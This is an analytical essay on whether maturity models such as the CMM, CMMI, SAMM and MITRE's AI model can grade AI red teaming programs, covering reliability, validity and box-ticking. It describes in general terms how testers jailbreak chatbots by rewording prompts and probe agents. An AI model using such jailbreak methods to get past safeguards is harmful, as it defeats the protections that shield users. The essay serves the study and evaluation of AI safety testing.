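# Whether maturity models can meaningfully grade AI red teaming programs

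## Maturity models and AI red teaming explained

AI red teaming is the practice of testing an AI model or system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The name comes from cybersecurity, which took it from military war games. If two developers both say they red team their models before release, a hospital choosing between them, an auditor or a regulator still can't tell whose program is better. One developer may have hired a few outside specialists for two weeks while the other keeps a permanent team with the power to delay a launch, and both could truthfully say they red team. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) held a workshop on AI testing where people from academia, government and industry acknowledged that the field had no best practices for red teaming. CSET thought it would be extremely valuable to be able to say that system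 A was red-teamed well compared with system B.

Maturity models rank organizations on ordered levels according to the practices they follow. Software buyers have used them for decades, and versions for AI now exist. The SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), a self-assessment from a security training organization, includes a question on adversarial testing and AI red teaming, scored from 0 to 5. A company with no AI-specific testing scores 0 or 1, while one with a dedicated AI red team program and automated attacks built into its software pipeline scores 4. A buyer such as a hospital needs to know whether a company that scores 4 finds and removes more of the dangerous flaws in its systems than a company that scores 2.

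### The five levels and the appraisal

The best-known maturity model is the Capability Maturity Model for software, or CMM. The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded center at Carnegie Mellon University, began building it in 1986 because the US government wanted a way to judge its software contractors. The model drew on work in manufacturing, where Philip Crosby, a writer on quality management, had described five stages through which firms adopt quality practices. Ron Radice and his colleagues at IBM adapted these stages to software, and Watts Humphrey brought their work to the Institute and added the idea of maturity levels.

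The Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model* (1993) explains the reasoning behind maturity models. An immature organization improvises. It sometimes produces excellent software, but the quality depends on the exceptional effort of a particular team and is lost when those people leave. A mature organization has a process that survives departures, so its past results are some guide to its next ones. The Institute used "capability" for the range of results one can expect from a process and "performance" for the results a project actually achieves. From early on, the model presented capability as one means of predicting how the next project would turn out.

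The CMM has five levels. Its successor, CMMI, kept all five and renamed two of them.

| Level | Name in the CMM | Name in CMMI | What the organization does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Initial | Works ad hoc; success depends on individuals |
| 2 | Repeatable | Managed | Plans and tracks projects well enough to repeat an earlier success on similar work |
| 3 | Defined | Defined | Documents a standard process, which every project adapts and uses |
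| 4 | Managed | Quantitatively Managed | Measures process and product quality in detail and steers by the numbers |
| 5 | Optimizing | Optimizing | Improves continuously, using those measurements and trials of new ideas |

The Institute described these levels as an ordinal scale, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Level 4 ranks above level 2 but cannot be called twice as good. Under the logic of these levels, a red teaming program with one brilliant attacker and no written methods would sit at level 1 however many flaws she found, because there is no evidence that her replacement would find them too.

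An organization gets its level from an appraisal. Under the Software Engineering Institute's *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3* (2010), a trained team of professionals compares what the organization does with a reference list of 22 process areas, such as risk management and verification. Each area has goals, and a cluster of practices that together satisfy them. CMMI's maturity levels make it a staged model: every practice area of one level must be in order before the appraisers can award the next. One unmet goal at level 2 therefore leaves an organization at level 1, even if it already does everything that level 3 asks for. (CMMI also has a "continuous" version, in which appraisers rate a single area from 0 to 3 and leave the rest alone.)

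Throughout, the appraisers look for processes that meet the goals. CMMI sets no performance targets. At level 4, an organization must manage its projects by numerical quality objectives, but it chooses those objectives itself.

### Models that prescribe and models that describe

Like CMMI, the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which volunteers maintain under the software security community OWASP, prescribes what a good organization should do. SAMM covers 15 security practices, each with three levels above a starting point of zero, and the activities become more formal and difficult at higher levels. It is looser than CMMI because each organization picks its own target level for each practice and the overall score is an average. OWASP's *Benchmark Report* points out that practices scored at 0, 3 and 3 average 2, which looks respectable even if the zero is for something as basic as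 building software securely. In a strict staged model, high scores in other practices could not offset the zero.

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) works differently. Gary McGraw, one of its creators, describes it in *BSIMM*, his archive of the early editions, as a study of existing security initiatives, not a how-to guide. Black Duck (2026), which now publishes it, collects the data through interviews, and its *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) draws on 111 organizations. In *Comparing BSIMM & SAMM*, Glas (2020) repeats the project's own comparison of this work to walking through a neighborhood and counting the houses that have a robot vacuum cleaner, without telling anyone to buy one.

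BSIMM does have levels, but they are easy to misread because they reflect how rare an activity is. An activity is level 1 if many companies carry it out and level 3 if few do. A company with many level 3 activities may be ahead of its peers, or its peers may have tried those activities and found them useless, and readers can't tell which from the levels alone.

The newer AI maturity models mostly follow the prescriptive approach, with some fixes. SANS tells respondents to give themselves at most a 2 for a practice if they have no document, policy or metric to show for it, and it caps a company's overall stage at one above its governance stage. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) takes its five levels from the CMM and attaches a few indicators to each level above the first. It says that meeting an indicator makes a level likely but does not prove it.

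### What happens in AI red teaming

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. This leaves a lot open, including who or what does the attacking. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 published exercises and methods. People did the attacking in 38 of them, and software, usually another AI model, did most of it in the other 190.

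The human attackers ranged from crowdworkers with no stated expertise to licensed professionals and security practitioners. Some had thirty minutes and others had two weeks. Their targets ranged from a plain chat window to a deployed agent (an AI system that can take actions through other software), which they reached through a programming interface. A tester with access to a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can also retrain the model or inspect its internals, as can anyone attacking an openly released model.

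A typical attack on a chatbot is a jailbreak, which rewords or disguises a request so that the model complies when it would otherwise refuse. The tester tries a prompt, reads the reply, changes the prompt and tries again. Someone also has to decide whether a reply counts as a failure, and practice varies. Feffer and colleagues found some instructions that never say what a harmful response would be, and others that list categories with criteria for each. A person, a second AI model or a simple keyword search may be used to assess the replies.

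If the reply counts, it becomes a finding. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated testing platform whose record of a finding can include a severity rating from "info" to "critical", a score between 0 and 1 for how completely the model complied, the prompt and response, the attack strategy, and a link to the whole conversation. Many teams also report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a defined set that produced the forbidden behavior.

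Someone then has to act on the finding. In ordinary software, a small change to the code often removes a vulnerability. But Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, so a developer may have to put other safeguards around the model, make the attack harder, and be more careful about whom to tell and when. A finding can also delay a release or change nothing at all. The outcome depends far more on the organization than on the person who typed the prompt.

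### The exercise, the program and the model

A red teaming exercise is a single round of such testing. A red teaming program is the standing organization behind the rounds: its people, their access, their methods, the process for turning findings into fixes, and the influence of findings on release decisions. CSET points out that an exercise captures a model at one moment, but the model, its safeguards and the team all change afterwards, so tracking these changes requires testing regularly or making it part of the developer's normal procedures.

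Good testers can work in a poorly organized program. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red team generative AI, quotes one practitioner whose team received a list of keywords and discussed only those, with no broader goal. A maturity model could in principle catch this problem because it comes from how the organization set up the work, whereas a report on the exercise alone might not show it.

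A program's quality is also distinct from the model's safety. A model with limited capabilities that can do little harm may be safe even if hardly anyone tested it. A strong team testing a badly flawed model will produce a long and alarming list of findings, which is to the team's credit. According to CSET, red teaming only attempts to measure security, not improve it, and can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. A short list of findings may therefore mean that the model is sound or that the search was lazy. The Cloud Security Alliance makes the same distinction for its own maturity model, which grades a company's security program and leaves other tools to assess whether a given AI project is secure.

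Attack success rates from different red teaming efforts are not always comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a new jailbreak that succeeds in 65 percent of attempts on a system where an older one succeeds in 40 percent. These figures show that the new jailbreak is better in general only if both rates estimate comparable quantities, under the same rules for what counts as success. Otherwise, it is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. The same caution applies to a buyer comparing rates published by two developers, each with its own prompts, judge and number of tries.

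### What people want a grade for

Guiding improvement is the least demanding use of a grade, and it requires little more than sensible practices and candid interviews. In the Software Engineering Institute's software process assessment, trained professionals identified an organization's most urgent process problems and helped win support for fixing them. If the advice is mediocre, the organization wastes some money, and its own staff can probably tell.

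Comparing organizations requires a score of 3 at one developer to mean the same as a 3 at another, even though different appraisers awarded the scores and the companies build different things. It also requires enough assessments of similar organizations. OWASP's benchmark for SAMM rested on 30 assessments, mostly of large multinationals, so a small firm that scores below the average learns little about how it compares with other small firms.

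The most consequential use of maturity grades is deciding who may sell or release a product. Software grades were used this way first, and the Institute's second procedure, the software capability evaluation, was designed to identify qualified contractors. Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues (1996), in *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods*, reported that the US Navy and Air Force were using assessment scores in awarding contracts, and that organizations had come under pressure to reach level 3 "without adequate empirical evidence" for the assumptions behind the standard. Two of the four were affiliated with the Institute itself. A wrong grade at this stage either excludes a sound developer or allows a dangerous model to be released. Before a regulator blocks a release because of a low grade, it should have evidence, beyond the graded practices looking sensible, that programs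 with low grades let more serious flaws through.

### Reliability and validity

A grade needs to be repeatable, which measurement researchers call reliability. Two appraisal teams that examine the same red teaming program in the same month should arrive at the same level. Grades based on test results can also vary because of how the tests are designed. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 attacks on five models, keeping the attacking model and its method fixed and changing only the written instructions, which had 45 versions. Attack success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. A grade based on those rates would partly depend on who wrote the instructions, unless the grading scheme set the same wording for everyone.

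Validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it claims to capture. One kind, content validity, is the extent to which the items in a measure fairly represent the whole subject, and it is usually checked by expert judgment. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of AI red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". A rubric that covered jailbreaks through a chat window but not agents that can send email or move money would therefore lack content validity, however carefully appraisers applied it.

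Construct validity is the extent to which a score tracks the intended concept rather than a related one. Goldenson and colleagues describe it as the extent to which different assessment methods measure the same thing. If a rubric gave points for written procedures, a developer with a large compliance department would score well. But if the rubric's ranking bore no relation to other signs of a good red team, such as how quickly it finds a known flaw, the rubric would be measuring paperwork. Even a precise measure can lack validity. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a test that counts a reply as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus", which anyone could apply without error but which would reveal nothing about safety.

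Predictive validity is the degree to which a grade given now predicts later results. A test for red teaming would grade a number of programs, then count failures in each developer's models over the following year or two, meaning serious flaws or harms that came to light after release and that testing should have caught. If better grades went with fewer failures, after allowing for differences in the models and in how hard outsiders looked, that would be some reason to trust the grades. Goldenson and colleagues thought this could be considered the most important kind of validity for process assessments. Good design can make a grade repeatable and ensure that it covers every topic experts can think of, but the grade may still fail to predict later results.

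People hold roughly three views on how to grade red teaming programs. Supporters of staged grading hold that an organization that adopts the right practices in the right order will find and fix flaws more reliably, so its level is worth knowing. Skeptics of process grades argue that once money or permission depends on a level, organizations learn to meet the wording of each requirement without achieving its intended effect. A third group would grade demonstrated performance, for example by planting known flaws in a test system and counting how many the red team finds.

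## The case for grading programs by stages

Supporters of staged grading think some practices do little good until others are in place, so an organization that skips the early ones would waste its effort on more advanced ones. If the supporters are right, an outsider can learn more from a program's level than from a count of its good practices, because the level shows which practices are likely to work.

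### Why measurement comes late

Humphrey (1987), in *Characterizing the Software Process*, based the argument on statistical control, which W. Edwards Deming had applied to Japanese industry after the Second World War. Work is under statistical control when repeating it in roughly the same way gives roughly the same result. Once work reaches that point, Humphrey argued, an organization can get consistently better results only by improving the process. It can't make orderly progress before then, because results vary for reasons nobody can trace and a manager who changes something won't know whether the change helped.

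Each level builds on the one before it. An organization at level 1 first needs basic controls, such as realistic commitments, limits on late changes, and a quality group with its own reporting line to senior management. Once its work is repeatable, the organization can write down how it does each task. Systematic measurement comes only after that, because people need to agree on what a task is before they can count anything about it.

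Humphrey reported that even a seemingly simple measure of programmer productivity, lines of code per month of work, could vary more than a hundredfold without agreed definitions. For modified programs, counting all the shipped code instead of only the new and changed code could change the figure by a factor of ten. Including or excluding managers, testers and support staff could change it by a factor of seven.

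He also knew that organizations can have procedures on paper and ignore them, so his test was to watch how an organization behaves in a crisis. If the staff abandon the procedures and go back to just coding and testing, the organization is probably at level 1.

From early trials on about 35 projects in ten industrial and government organizations, Humphrey concluded that the framework gave a reasonable picture of the organizations and quickly identified their main problems. The trials support using the levels to describe organizations, but they don't show whether organizations at higher levels ship fewer defects.

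He also wrote that process data "must not be used to compare projects or individuals," because projects differ too much and people can't be relied on to report their own performance honestly. But he intended the Defense Department to use the levels to judge software organizations. By the same reasoning, a regulator could check whether an AI developer logs its red team's findings consistently, but should not rank developers by how many findings they log.

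### Curtis's defense of the CMM

Bill Curtis, who had helped write the CMM, defended it against an attack by James Bach in *A Mature View of the CMM*. Curtis wrote that a golf instructor can't help a beginner who swings differently every time. Once the beginner can repeat a swing, "however inelegant", the instructor has something to improve.

Curtis's example of peer review, in which programmers check each other's work, is more useful for red teaming. He considered these reviews extremely powerful, yet they are among the first things a project drops when its schedule is absurdly short. An organization that can't set realistic deadlines therefore can't protect its reviews, even if its staff know how to run them well. He pointed to IBM Federal Systems, whose officials had admitted in the business press that bypassing their own standard processes to meet an unrealistic schedule caused their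 troubles on a large project for the Federal Aviation Administration.

Red teaming rewards inventiveness, which written procedures might stifle. Curtis answered the same worry about programmers by citing Humphrey's distinction between discipline, which sets common standards for methods and the working environment, and regimentation, which dictates how people do the work itself. On this view, a tester who doesn't have to rebuild her tools for every exercise has more time to invent attacks.

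Curtis wrote that nothing in the CMM forbids an organization from adopting a higher-level practice early, but that the organization risks discarding the practice or using it badly, especially if the practice is two or more levels up. Higher-level practices therefore tend to depend on lower-level ones, with exceptions that vary by organization, whereas CMMI's staged scoring treats the dependency as absolute.

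He also reported that the Software Engineering Institute taught people who evaluated contract bidders not to score levels. They were supposed to profile each bidder's strengths and weaknesses and compare the risks of hiring each one. So even a leading defender of the CMM thought a single number was the wrong tool for choosing between suppliers, which is what a buyer of AI would want to use it for.

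### Necessary but not sufficient

Neither man claimed that a good process is enough. Curtis quoted a later book by Humphrey, which says that "attracting the best people is vital" but that an organization must also support them with a well-managed process. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues made a similar point about tools, arguing that an undisciplined project can't benefit from better methods.

If certain practices are necessary for good red teaming but don't guarantee it, low grades are more informative than high ones. A program without those practices is unlikely to work, so a low grade would be a serious warning. A high grade would mean only that the practices are in place, and the testers might still be mediocre.

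The claim that process is necessary is also much easier to defend for a program that works year after year than for a single successful exercise. A few gifted outsiders can find a dangerous flaw in a model whose developer has no process, but they can't make sure that someone fixes the flaw, checks the fix and looks for the flaw again in the next release.

Supporters also argue that practices can be inspected before anything goes wrong. Ordinary software produces plenty of defects to count, but serious AI failures may be rare, and those discovered after release come to light too late to prevent it. Suppose one developer has a serious failure every four years on average and another has one every two years, with failures occurring at random. In any given year, the better developer has about a 78 percent chance of no failures and the worse one about a 61 percent chance, so a regulator would learn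 very little from a clean year about which developer it was looking at.

If failures are too rare to judge a developer by, they are also too rare to show quickly that the graded practices prevent them. Supporters of grading by stages then have to defend the practices on other grounds, such as experience in software or how some practices depend on others.

### The argument applied to red teaming

That logic is strongest for record keeping. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its models leak personal data less often than they did last year. It can't count the leaks reliably if one tester described them in emails and another filed records with severity ratings. A common format solves part of the problem, but the developer also needs to know how many attempts the testers made, since ten leaks in 100 attempts is a much higher rate than ten in 10,000.

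*Continuous Red Teaming*, a chapter of an online handbook on attacking AI systems, includes a sample script that illustrates the difficulty. The script divides logged findings by attempts to get a "bypass rate" for each model version. In its invented data, version 1.0 has two findings from 500 attempts and version 2.0 has two from 5,000, so the rate drops from 0.4 percent to 0.04 percent. But according to a comment in the code, the second round used automated attacks, which can produce attempts in bulk. The tenfold improvement could come entirely from the change of method, a problem that Humphrey's lines of code also had.

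Checking a fix also depends on earlier work, because the team must be able to rerun the original attack. To do that, it needs to have saved the exact prompts, the model version, the settings and any tools the model could use. It also needs a record of how often the attack worked, since a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose an attack succeeded in one try out of ten before the fix. If the fix did nothing, there would still be a 35 percent chance of seeing ten failures in a row afterwards. The team would need 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5 percent. A team that saved only a screenshot of the successful attack can't do this calculation because it doesn't know the original success rate.

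The handbook chapter arranges such practices into four levels designed specifically for AI red teaming. It is one example and not an industry standard, but it is detailed enough to show which levels depend on the ones below them.

| Level | Typical practices | What they need from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc and reactive | Tests late in development or after an incident; public lists of jailbreaks; no formal tracking of fixes | Nothing |
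| 2. Structured and repeatable | Campaigns with a stated goal; consistent reports; findings sorted by a shared catalog of attack techniques | Very little; a new program could begin here |
| 3. Proactive and integrated | Automated attacks on every model update; checks that old flaws have not returned; tracking of time to fix | Consistent reports and saved attacks |
| 4. Adversarial emulation | Imitation of particular attackers; AI agents that attack continuously; war games; testers from many disciplines | Automation, for the AI agents; little for the rest |

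Level 3 depends on level 2, because an automated check for old flaws needs a store of old attacks to run and a settled rule for scoring whether they succeed. Level 4 follows level 3 mostly by convention, since a small developer could invite a biologist and a fraud investigator to its first exercise, or ask its testers to behave like a particular criminal group, without having automated anything.

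Influence over releases doesn't fit neatly into a sequence of stages either. An executive can give the red team the power to delay a launch on the day she hires it. Curtis's point about peer review suggests she should do this early, because testing is easy to cut when a launch date is close. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, and appropriate security checks were not done. An appraiser applying Humphrey's crisis test would want to know about such an episode before reading any written procedure.

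Finding flaws depends less on order than recording, measuring, fixing and retesting them do. The dependency argument therefore justifies a sequence for those four activities, but it is a much weaker reason to grade the skill and imagination of the search by stages. A strict staged model for red teaming would need to limit its must-pass rules to those four activities. Otherwise, teams that are good at finding flaws would get lower grades for not following an arbitrary order.

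In Humphrey's account, organizations at level 2 do well because they have done similar work before, and he thought a group experienced in writing compilers would probably struggle to write a control program. A red team with two years' practice on chatbots may be in the same position when its employer releases its first agent, yet its level would still reflect the chatbot work. Curtis wrote that the CMM was meant for established organizations with customers who expect reliable products on time, and not for advanced research laboratories, but the leading AI developers are both.

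### What existing schemes grade

Security teams were grading red teaming by stages before AI developers took an interest. *Illusion of Control*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, applies CMMI's five levels to penetration testing programs, which look for ways to break into an organization's systems. *Know Thyself*, from the financial industry cybersecurity group FS-ISAC, describes a more detailed model that staff at the insurer Humana built for internal red teams. The model has five levels and covers 27 subjects, grouped under people, process, program and technology.

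Seven of the 27 subjects in the Humana model, the largest group, cover the red team's relationships with other parts of the company, such as its lawyers. Others include how the team chooses its operations. Humana's red team had found an existing three-level model too coarse for planning, and it wanted a format that executives already recognized. In *You've Gained +2 Perception!*, a conference talk about a red team maturity model, Harrell and Stroup also stressed that red teamers must be able to support the business side. These aims suit a tool that guides improvement, but a team can work well with the rest of the company and still miss serious flaws.

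Among maturity models for AI, the one from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, is closest to the CMM. *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023) has 20 multiple-choice questions, one for each dimension of an organization's use of AI. The organization answers them itself, and in a small unit one knowledgeable person may do so. If departments are at different levels, the organization usually gets the lowest one.

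One of the 20 questions covers testing, and its answers follow Humphrey's sequence closely. At level 1 the organization tests AI as it would any other software. At level 2 it uses some techniques specific to AI, and at level 3 it standardizes them, along with security audits. At level 4 it audits test results and collects measurements to check against quality targets, and at level 5 it uses trends in those results to improve. MITRE requires an organization to meet the benchmarks of one level before it claims the next, but adds that not everyone will need level 5. The model measures how well an organization adopts AI, so a high score on this question may be weak evidence of how hard anyone tried to break the system.

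Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, took a different route. They turned the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into 60 statements grouped under nine topics. One reads, "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems." An evaluator judges each statement on three things:

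- how much of the relevant NIST guidance the company covers
- how robust the activity is, including whether it is regular, systematic and properly funded
- how many kinds of people, inside and outside the company, contribute to it

Each of these earns one point for low, two for medium and three for high. Three points in total give the statement a score of 1, four or five give a 2, six or seven a 3, eight a 4, and nine a 5. A company that does thorough, well-funded security testing but consults only its own engineers would get seven points and a score of 3. The evaluator then averages the scores by type of activity or by concern, such as privacy, so a strength can make up for a weakness, as in SAMM.

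Dotan and colleagues deliberately dropped the single order of stages. They observed that Microsoft's model for AI ethics places support from senior management at the last stage, which may suit a large corporation. In small companies, the founder often starts the effort, so that support comes first. One startup told them it feared a low score for having no written company-wide policies, although it was already doing the work. Such differences make it hard to apply one order of stages to every AI developer, from a ten-person startup to Google.

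Outside groups also publicly rate AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives them letter grades, and the nonprofit SaferAI rates their risk management. Both ratings cover a company's safety practices broadly, so neither grades its red teaming program separately.

Dotan and colleagues report that they sought feedback on their model's accuracy, clarity, relevance and ease of use through trial runs and consultations with startup leaders, investors and ethics experts, including members of the NIST team behind the framework. They expected scores to vary widely between evaluators, and they chose not to grade whether a company's efforts actually reduce harm. The Humana team arrived at its 27 subjects by repeatedly breaking down the question of what makes a red team effective, and MITRE drew on a review of commercial models and on CMMI's appraisal methods. Both approaches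 may help with content validity, but neither establishes predictive validity. *Continuous Red Teaming* states that level 1 programs take 15 to 20 days on average to fix a flaw and level 3 programs under three days, but it gives no source for these figures.

### The White House Accord and the demand for audits

Demand for ways to judge AI developers' safety work has grown quickly since September 29, 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, outside assessments of those controls, and a board committee to review progress. Duball notes that the government announced no way to enforce the promises, which President Trump called "morally binding".

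In December the signatories agreed to dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are partly meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", a risk that red teams commonly test for.

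Auditors need criteria to audit against. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may perform an assessment or what independence requires. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigor. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the major risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but her examples are still plausible. She wants assessors to use defined criteria, disclose conflicts of interest and state what they left out.

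A maturity model could supply the defined criteria, but it would not address conflicts of interest. The accord's minimum standards also fit the argument from necessity better than a five-level ranking would, since a minimum only has to identify programs that lack something essential. The dependencies that hold for red teaming suggest that a minimum standard should include a common record for findings, saved attacks that the team can rerun, a retest after every fix, and testing time that can't be cut to meet a launch date.

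## The case that process grades reward box-ticking

A developer could meet a sensible minimum standard on paper and still have a poor red team. Critics of process grades expect organizations to tick boxes, satisfying the wording of a requirement but not its purpose, whenever a contract or permission depends on the grade. Some of the critics' complaints about software grades would hold even if every organization answered honestly.

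### Eighty-five yes/no questions

The Software Engineering Institute created the software capability evaluation in 1987 so the Defense Department could grade its software contractors. In *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (1991) examined how the evaluation turned answers into grades, particularly how statistically reliable the method was. They concluded that the government should abandon the system because its flaws were too deep to repair. In a 2009 update of the same title, they called the evaluation's 85 yes/no questions an "astonishingly sparse" basis for a label that could bar a company from bidding on federal contracts.

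A grade based on a short list of yes/no questions can easily be wrong. Suppose a level requires twelve yes answers, and an appraiser records each answer correctly 95 percent of the time. A company that deserves all twelve would get them only 54 percent of the time, and would otherwise be graded a level too low. If the scheme allowed a few missing yes answers, companies could skip whichever practices they liked least. A yes also doesn't show how well a company carries out a practice. A company that checks every line of new code and one that holds a ten-minute meeting once a week can both say that they review their code.

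Humphrey and Curtis (1991) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Comments on 'a critical look'*. They thought the article had misunderstood the purpose of the evaluations, how they worked in practice and the statistics behind the levels. They also pointed out that the Institute told its auditors not to base contract recommendations on maturity grades.

That reply shows that the Institute didn't want grades to decide contracts, but it was little help to bidders with low grades, because buyers used the grades anyway. In *Bursting the CMM Hype*, an investigation for CIO magazine, Koch (2004) reported that many US agencies had come to insist on at least level 3. A buyer with dozens of bids can narrow them down faster with a single number than with a profile of strengths and weaknesses.

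Bollinger and McGowan later softened their criticism. By 2009 they considered CMMI the best available description of the minimum that makers of truly important software must do, though still "necessary, but not sufficient". The Institute had by then replaced the questionnaire with teams who examine documents and interview staff, so much of the original complaint about thin evidence no longer applied. The complaint does apply to some new AI self-assessments, such as MITRE's and the SANS Institute's, which each ask only one question about testing.

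### Bach's objections and Curtis's answers

In *The Immaturity of CMM*, Bach (1994) criticized the model itself as a general recipe for better software. Bach, who had worked at the personal computer software company Borland, said he didn't know whether the CMM suited its original purpose of evaluating government contractors.

Bach objected first that the CMM had no theory behind it. He argued that it rested on the experience of knowledgeable people, so a model based on the experience of other knowledgeable people would be equally valid. Borland's teams held project post-mortems, which looked to Bach like a form of defect prevention, yet the CMM reserves defect prevention for level 5. Curtis answered that the model is based on a theory, drawn from Deming, Crosby and other writers on quality, that a process has to be repeatable before anyone can improve it. He thought that whether this counted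 as a theory was an academic debate.

Curtis's principle holds for measuring and retesting, but it doesn't explain why a team should wait until level 5 to hold a post-mortem. Bach was probably right that a team could benefit from one on its first project.

Bach accepted that the CMM had plenty of success stories, but he thought they could just as well show that people who work together to achieve anything tend to make progress. Nobody had compared the CMM with other approaches under controlled conditions, and companies had little reason to publicize their failures with it. Curtis wrote that the Institute would have liked to run a controlled experiment but had "found few volunteers for the control group." He pointed to a growing body of case studies.

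He also admitted that many organizations made no lasting gains after an assessment, and blamed weak executive support and poorly run improvement projects. He may often have been right, but no case study can count against the model if failures are always blamed on the organization and successes are always credited to the model. Researchers later statistically compared organizations at different maturity levels, which is a fairer test.

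Bach's complaint that the CMM "reveres process, but ignores people" matters most for red teaming. He asked readers to imagine a written process for playing good chess. Such a process exists, but only a computer can use it, and he thought developing software was at least as hard as playing chess. Curtis replied that the CMM covers coordination among people who are already talented, not individual performance, because poor coordination ruins many projects with talented staff. He was working on a separate model for recruiting, training and keeping good people.

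This is an admission that a CMM level leaves out individual skill. That gap may be tolerable on a large software project, where hundreds of people have to fit their work together. But a red team might have five members, and its results might depend on whether one of them thinks of an attack nobody has tried. A grade that ignores skill misses much more of what matters in such a team.

Bach's favorite evidence was the success of companies that would rate poorly on the CMM. Microsoft, Apple, Borland and their competitors would probably all have been rated level 1, because many such firms rarely managed their requirements documents as formally as level 2 requires. A government auditor told Bach that IBM had scored high, but IBM still botched its project for the Federal Aviation Administration.

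Curtis told him to count the failures too. Most personal computer software companies had already disappeared. The survivors shipped late and with defects, and one large company made customers agree to use its software at their "sole risk". They could get away with this because few competitors were faster or more reliable.

Both men argued mostly from commercial success, which also depends on timing and luck. Microsoft's profits show that a company can prosper at level 1, but not whether its software would have had fewer defects at level 3. Defects matter more than profits to an AI regulator. The IBM case is more awkward for grading because, if the trouble came from bypassing standard processes, as Curtis maintained, the high grade was for processes that the company abandoned under pressure.

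Bach hasn't changed his mind about the CMM as a philosophy. When he reposted the essay in 2019, he wrote that "not a shred of actual evidence" had ever supported it. In 1999, though, he had conceded that the CMM was useful and harmless as a list of issues worth thinking about.

Curtis largely agreed with Bach about what Bach called "level envy", in which organizations stop trying to improve their work and try to reach the next level instead. Curtis had heard executives at respected companies repeat the slogan "Level 5 by 1995!", which they cut to level 2 or 3 as the date approached. He wrote that the follow-up assessment in such programs puts everyone under great pressure, and that people give canned answers because they want the rating more than they want to find real problems. Bach thought the model's structure caused this, but Curtis thought organizations were ignoring the Institute's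 advice.

### How a useful practice becomes a poor measure

Box-ticking doesn't require anyone to lie. It can start with a practice that a few organizations adopt because they want the results.

Suppose 20 out of 100 AI developers hire outside red teams because they want to find flaws. These developers give the testers time and access, and catch 80 percent of serious flaws before release. The other 80 developers catch 50 percent. A rubric designer notices the difference and awards points for hiring an outside red team. At this stage the item is a good one, because developers with an outside red team catch 30 percentage points more of their serious flaws.

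Then a large customer starts to demand the points. Another 70 developers hire outside teams, but most of them care more about the points than the findings, so they look for the cheapest arrangement that fits the wording. Ten do it properly and reach 80 percent, while the other 60 buy the cheap version and stay at 50. The 90 developers with the item now catch 60 percent on average, against 50 percent for the ten without it, so the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10. If the last ten developers join in, buyers won't be able to use the item to distinguish between developers, because all of them will have it.

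In this invented example, the requirement leads ten more developers to test properly, which raises the average catch rate across all 100 from 56 to 59 percent. A regulator who only wanted better testing might be fairly pleased. But the item has lost most of its value to a buyer who relies on it to choose between developers. The original evidence for the item was sound, so a grade that a study finds predictive when nothing depends on it may stop being predictive once something does.

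Research on organizations describes a similar sequence. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which early adopters of a practice tended to benefit from it, while later adopters did not gain the same value. According to an older theory in the field, latecomers adopt a practice mainly to look legitimate to their peers.

### One red teaming item, met cheaply

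A rubric for AI red teaming might include the item "external red team engaged before release". A developer that wants to find flaws and one that only wants the points could both meet it, but in very different ways.

| What the wording leaves open | A serious engagement | The cheapest one that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as external | Specialists with no other business with the developer | Two contractors from a firm that already works for it |
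| Access | The model with and without its safeguards, plus its tools and logs | The public chat window, with the usual limits on use |
| Time | Six weeks | Three days |
| Version tested | The one about to be released | One from a month earlier |
| Effect on release | Findings go to an executive who can delay the launch | Findings go to the product team once the launch date is public |

Each shortcut in testing makes a serious flaw easier to miss. If an attack works once in 1,000 tries, testers with time for 3,000 tries have a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while testers with time for 300 have a 26 percent chance. Testers limited to a chat window can't find out what an agent does with a company's email. If they test an old version, they miss any flaws introduced in the last month of training. And if they find something serious after the launch date is public, the company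 will probably put off fixing it until the next release.

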